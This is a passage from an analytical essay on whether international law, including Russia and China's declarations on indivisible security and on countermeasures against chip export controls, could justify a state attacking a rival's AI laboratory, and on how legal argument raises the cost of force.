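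The joint declarations extend the idea beyond Europe. Russia and China endorsed "equal and indivisible security" in 2016 and again in 2025, when they added respect for the security interests of all states. In May 2026, they said that one state's security "cannot be ensured at the expense of another", according to the translation Lottaz (2026) published as *Russia & China issue Declaration on Multipolarity*. In a longer statement from the same visit, published by Friends of Socialist China, they accused some nuclear powers of violating the principle by placing weapons near others.

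The argument applies better to superintelligence than to NATO. A state with sole control of a superintelligent system might be able to dictate terms to every other country, while a neighbour that joins a defensive alliance may never threaten Russia. China could say that the United States was making itself completely secure by making every other country insecure. Many governments without an AI industry would probably sympathise.

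Sympathy for the principle of indivisible security would not make it a legal ground for force. The OSCE documents that set it out are political commitments, and China does not belong to the organisation. A government that bombed a laboratory on that basis would be enforcing a vague, non-binding norm against a state that reads it differently. Since 2019, Lavrov has accused the West of enforcing norms in this way.

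An opponent could quote Russia and China's own statements against them. The 2025 Declaration says that each country may choose its own path of development (paragraph 7) and rejects the imposition of one state's will on another (paragraph 11). The May 2026 passage on indivisible security says that states should settle disagreements peacefully. Russia and China might reply that indivisible security merely helps to interpret binding duties, such as good faith and the ban on threats of force. Even so, a breach of those duties would not by itself permit a missile strike. Russia seems to have recognised this problem in 2022, when it based its formal case for invading Ukraine on Article 51 after months of arguing about indivisible security.

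Washington could also invoke the same principle against China if a Chinese company took the lead. The principle is more useful as a reason to negotiate limits that apply to both sides. A study described in Tampere University's *New book publication on indivisible security* proposes something similar for Europe, redefining indivisible security to be compatible with sovereignty and international law.

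### Countermeasures against export controls

American restrictions on selling advanced chips give China a more specific grievance. If those restrictions are unlawful, China may take countermeasures, which could in principle include a cyber operation against an American laboratory. In paragraph 8 of the 2025 Declaration, the two governments condemn unilateral sanctions that violate sovereign equality or non-interference. Ku reports that China has long supported General Assembly resolutions that treat coercive economic sanctions as interference but not as a use of force. China can therefore cite the chip controls as an earlier American wrong, but it cannot easily call them an armed attack.

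It is hard to show that the controls break a treaty. China's best argument is that they violate World Trade Organization (WTO) rules limiting export restrictions, and it filed a complaint there in December 2022. The United States relies on an exception for national security. Russia has undermined any Chinese reply by arguing, in a dispute with Ukraine, that each state decides for itself what that exception covers. A WTO panel rejected this reading in 2019, although Russia won the case on its facts.

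WTO members have also agreed to seek redress for trade violations through the organisation's own procedures. An opponent would quote paragraph 10, in which Russia and China say that states shall resolve disputes by the means "that they have agreed upon". China would have a decent answer, because the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, when the United States had blocked the appointment of its judges, and Washington can therefore stall a ruling by appealing. That would strengthen China's case for retaliating in trade much more than it would justify hacking a laboratory.

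Even against an unlawful export ban, a countermeasure must not involve force, must be proportionate to the injury, and must have effects that the state taking it can reverse as far as possible. A missile strike would not qualify because it uses force. Corrupting a training run might qualify if the company could return to a clean copy. Chatham House (2024) considers the existing rules flexible enough for covert and rapid responses to unlawful cyber operations, so secrecy alone might not disqualify a countermeasure.

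The purpose of the operation would be a bigger problem. A countermeasure against export controls must aim to get the controls lifted, so if Washington lifted them, China would have to stop its sabotage, even if the American company was weeks from building superintelligence. A government that was really trying to prevent superintelligence would not stop, and it could then no longer justify the sabotage as a countermeasure.

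Russia or China also could not easily claim to be acting on behalf of humanity. Chatham House finds too little evidence that states injured only indirectly may take countermeasures in the general interest, though support for the idea has grown since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Both governments have good reason to resist the idea, because Western lawyers can use it to defend giving Russia's frozen reserves to Ukraine. In their May 2026 statement, the two presidents reserved countermeasures over seized assets for the "injured State".

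China can also respond to the chip controls with trade restrictions. In 2023 it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips. Such restrictions are far easier to defend than sabotage, but they make it harder for China to argue that export controls are unlawful in themselves.

### What an attacked state could do with the position

The Security Council would be of little use to either side, because the attacker could veto any condemnation. But nine Council members can call an emergency session of the General Assembly without facing a veto, as the Council did after Russia invaded Ukraine. Since April 2022 the Assembly has also had to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto.

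A majority in the UN General Assembly can condemn an attack but cannot order compensation, and support can shrink when money is at stake. In March 2022, 141 states voted to deplore Russia's invasion of Ukraine. That November, only 94 voted for a register of damage, intended as a step towards making Russia pay, and 14 voted against. China voted against the register, and its opponents would surely cite that vote if it asked for a similar one after an attack destroyed one of its data centres.

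An attacked state need not worry much if other governments stay quiet. At the Security Council's informal meeting on self-defence in February 2021, most participating states said that their silence does not mean they accept another state's claim, according to the summary in de la Fuente (2021), *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Permanent Representative of Mexico*. Participants also complained that letters sent under Article 51 are hard to find and have no required content. Because other governments may not have seen the attacker's letter, the victim should answer it publicly and in detail.

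A dated protest would support a claim for compensation or later countermeasures, and would help the victim argue self-defence if the attacks continued, but it cannot make an armed reprisal lawful.

The joint position might be most useful to a smaller country. If China or Russia attacked an American company's data centre in the Gulf, the host government could quote both powers' declarations against them and ask the other members of the Group of Friends whether they agreed. Those members would find the attack awkward to defend and could not dismiss the texts as Western inventions.

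Russia and China could not rely on each other's support either. Their May 2026 statement describes the relationship as non-aligned, and *Putin-Xi Summit Reveals Friction* (Lozinskaya, 2026) points to cracks in it. Since China only abstained on the invasion of Ukraine, it might do no more if Russia bombed an American laboratory.

### Whether legal argument makes force more costly

Some scholars doubt that any of this would influence a government that wanted to attack. Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner argued in *The Limits of International Law* (2005) that states follow international law when it suits their interests. Anderson's Lawfare comments on the 2016 Declaration reflect a similar suspicion.

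The Suez crisis of 1956 partly supports the sceptics. Britain's prime minister, Anthony Eden, kept the Foreign Office's chief legal adviser out of the planning because he knew that the lawyers would object. Britain and France then attacked Egypt and vetoed the UN Security Council's response. But the General Assembly called for a ceasefire by 64 votes to 5, the United States refused to support the falling pound, and Britain stopped within days. That same week the Assembly told the Soviet Union to withdraw from Hungary, and Moscow ignored it. American financial pressure explains most of the difference. Britain's critics could use the law to make a common demand, but they needed a powerful government to enforce it.

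The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is closer to a dispute over AI, because the danger was a weapons programme rather than an attack in progress. American officials avoided citing Article 51 to justify their naval blockade of Cuba, partly because they feared how other states might use the precedent. They relied instead on a vote of the Organization of American States. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser at the time, later argued that law had helped to shape the decision. Fear of nuclear war surely mattered more, but a Chinese adviser could raise the same practical concern today, that a strike on an American laboratory would give Washington a precedent for striking a Chinese one.

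Legal objections can also lead other countries to refuse to help an attacker. In March 2003 Turkey's parliament fell three votes short of letting American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil. The war's legitimacy was a central issue in the debate, though money and public hostility also mattered. More recently, Spain refused to cooperate fully in the 2026 war with Iran. Experiments suggest that legal objections affect voters too. Sarah Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace found in 2016 that Americans became less supportive of drone strikes when told that the strikes broke international law, but hardly reacted to claims that they were ineffective. This probably doesn't apply to Russia or China, where the government controls most of what people hear about a war.

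Patell and Guest consider whether the United States could reassure its rivals by publicly promising not to use advanced AI to destroy them. They explain that breaking the promise would damage the government's reputation, but the gains from dominance might be so large that it would accept the damage. The same reasoning applies to a state that fears domination. If Xi were certain that an American system would soon end China's independence, the embarrassment of violating the 2025 Declaration would not stop him.

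But he would probably not be certain. Patell and Guest stress that rivals may doubt whether such dominance is possible, whether the United States is close to it and whether Washington would abuse it. A leader with those doubts has reason to weigh smaller harms, including losing allies and setting a dangerous precedent. Legal arguments are therefore more likely to delay an attack or push a government towards covert methods than to stop an attack the government considers necessary for survival.

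China would lose more than Russia by attacking first. Ku predicted that Beijing would use its strict reading of the Charter to win other governments' support against American cyber operations, and China can still do that because it has not claimed a right of preventive self-defence. Russia has already lost some of this support. In June 2022 Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, sat beside Putin at a forum in St Petersburg and declined to recognise Donetsk and Luhansk as states, although Russian troops had helped keep him in power five months earlier.
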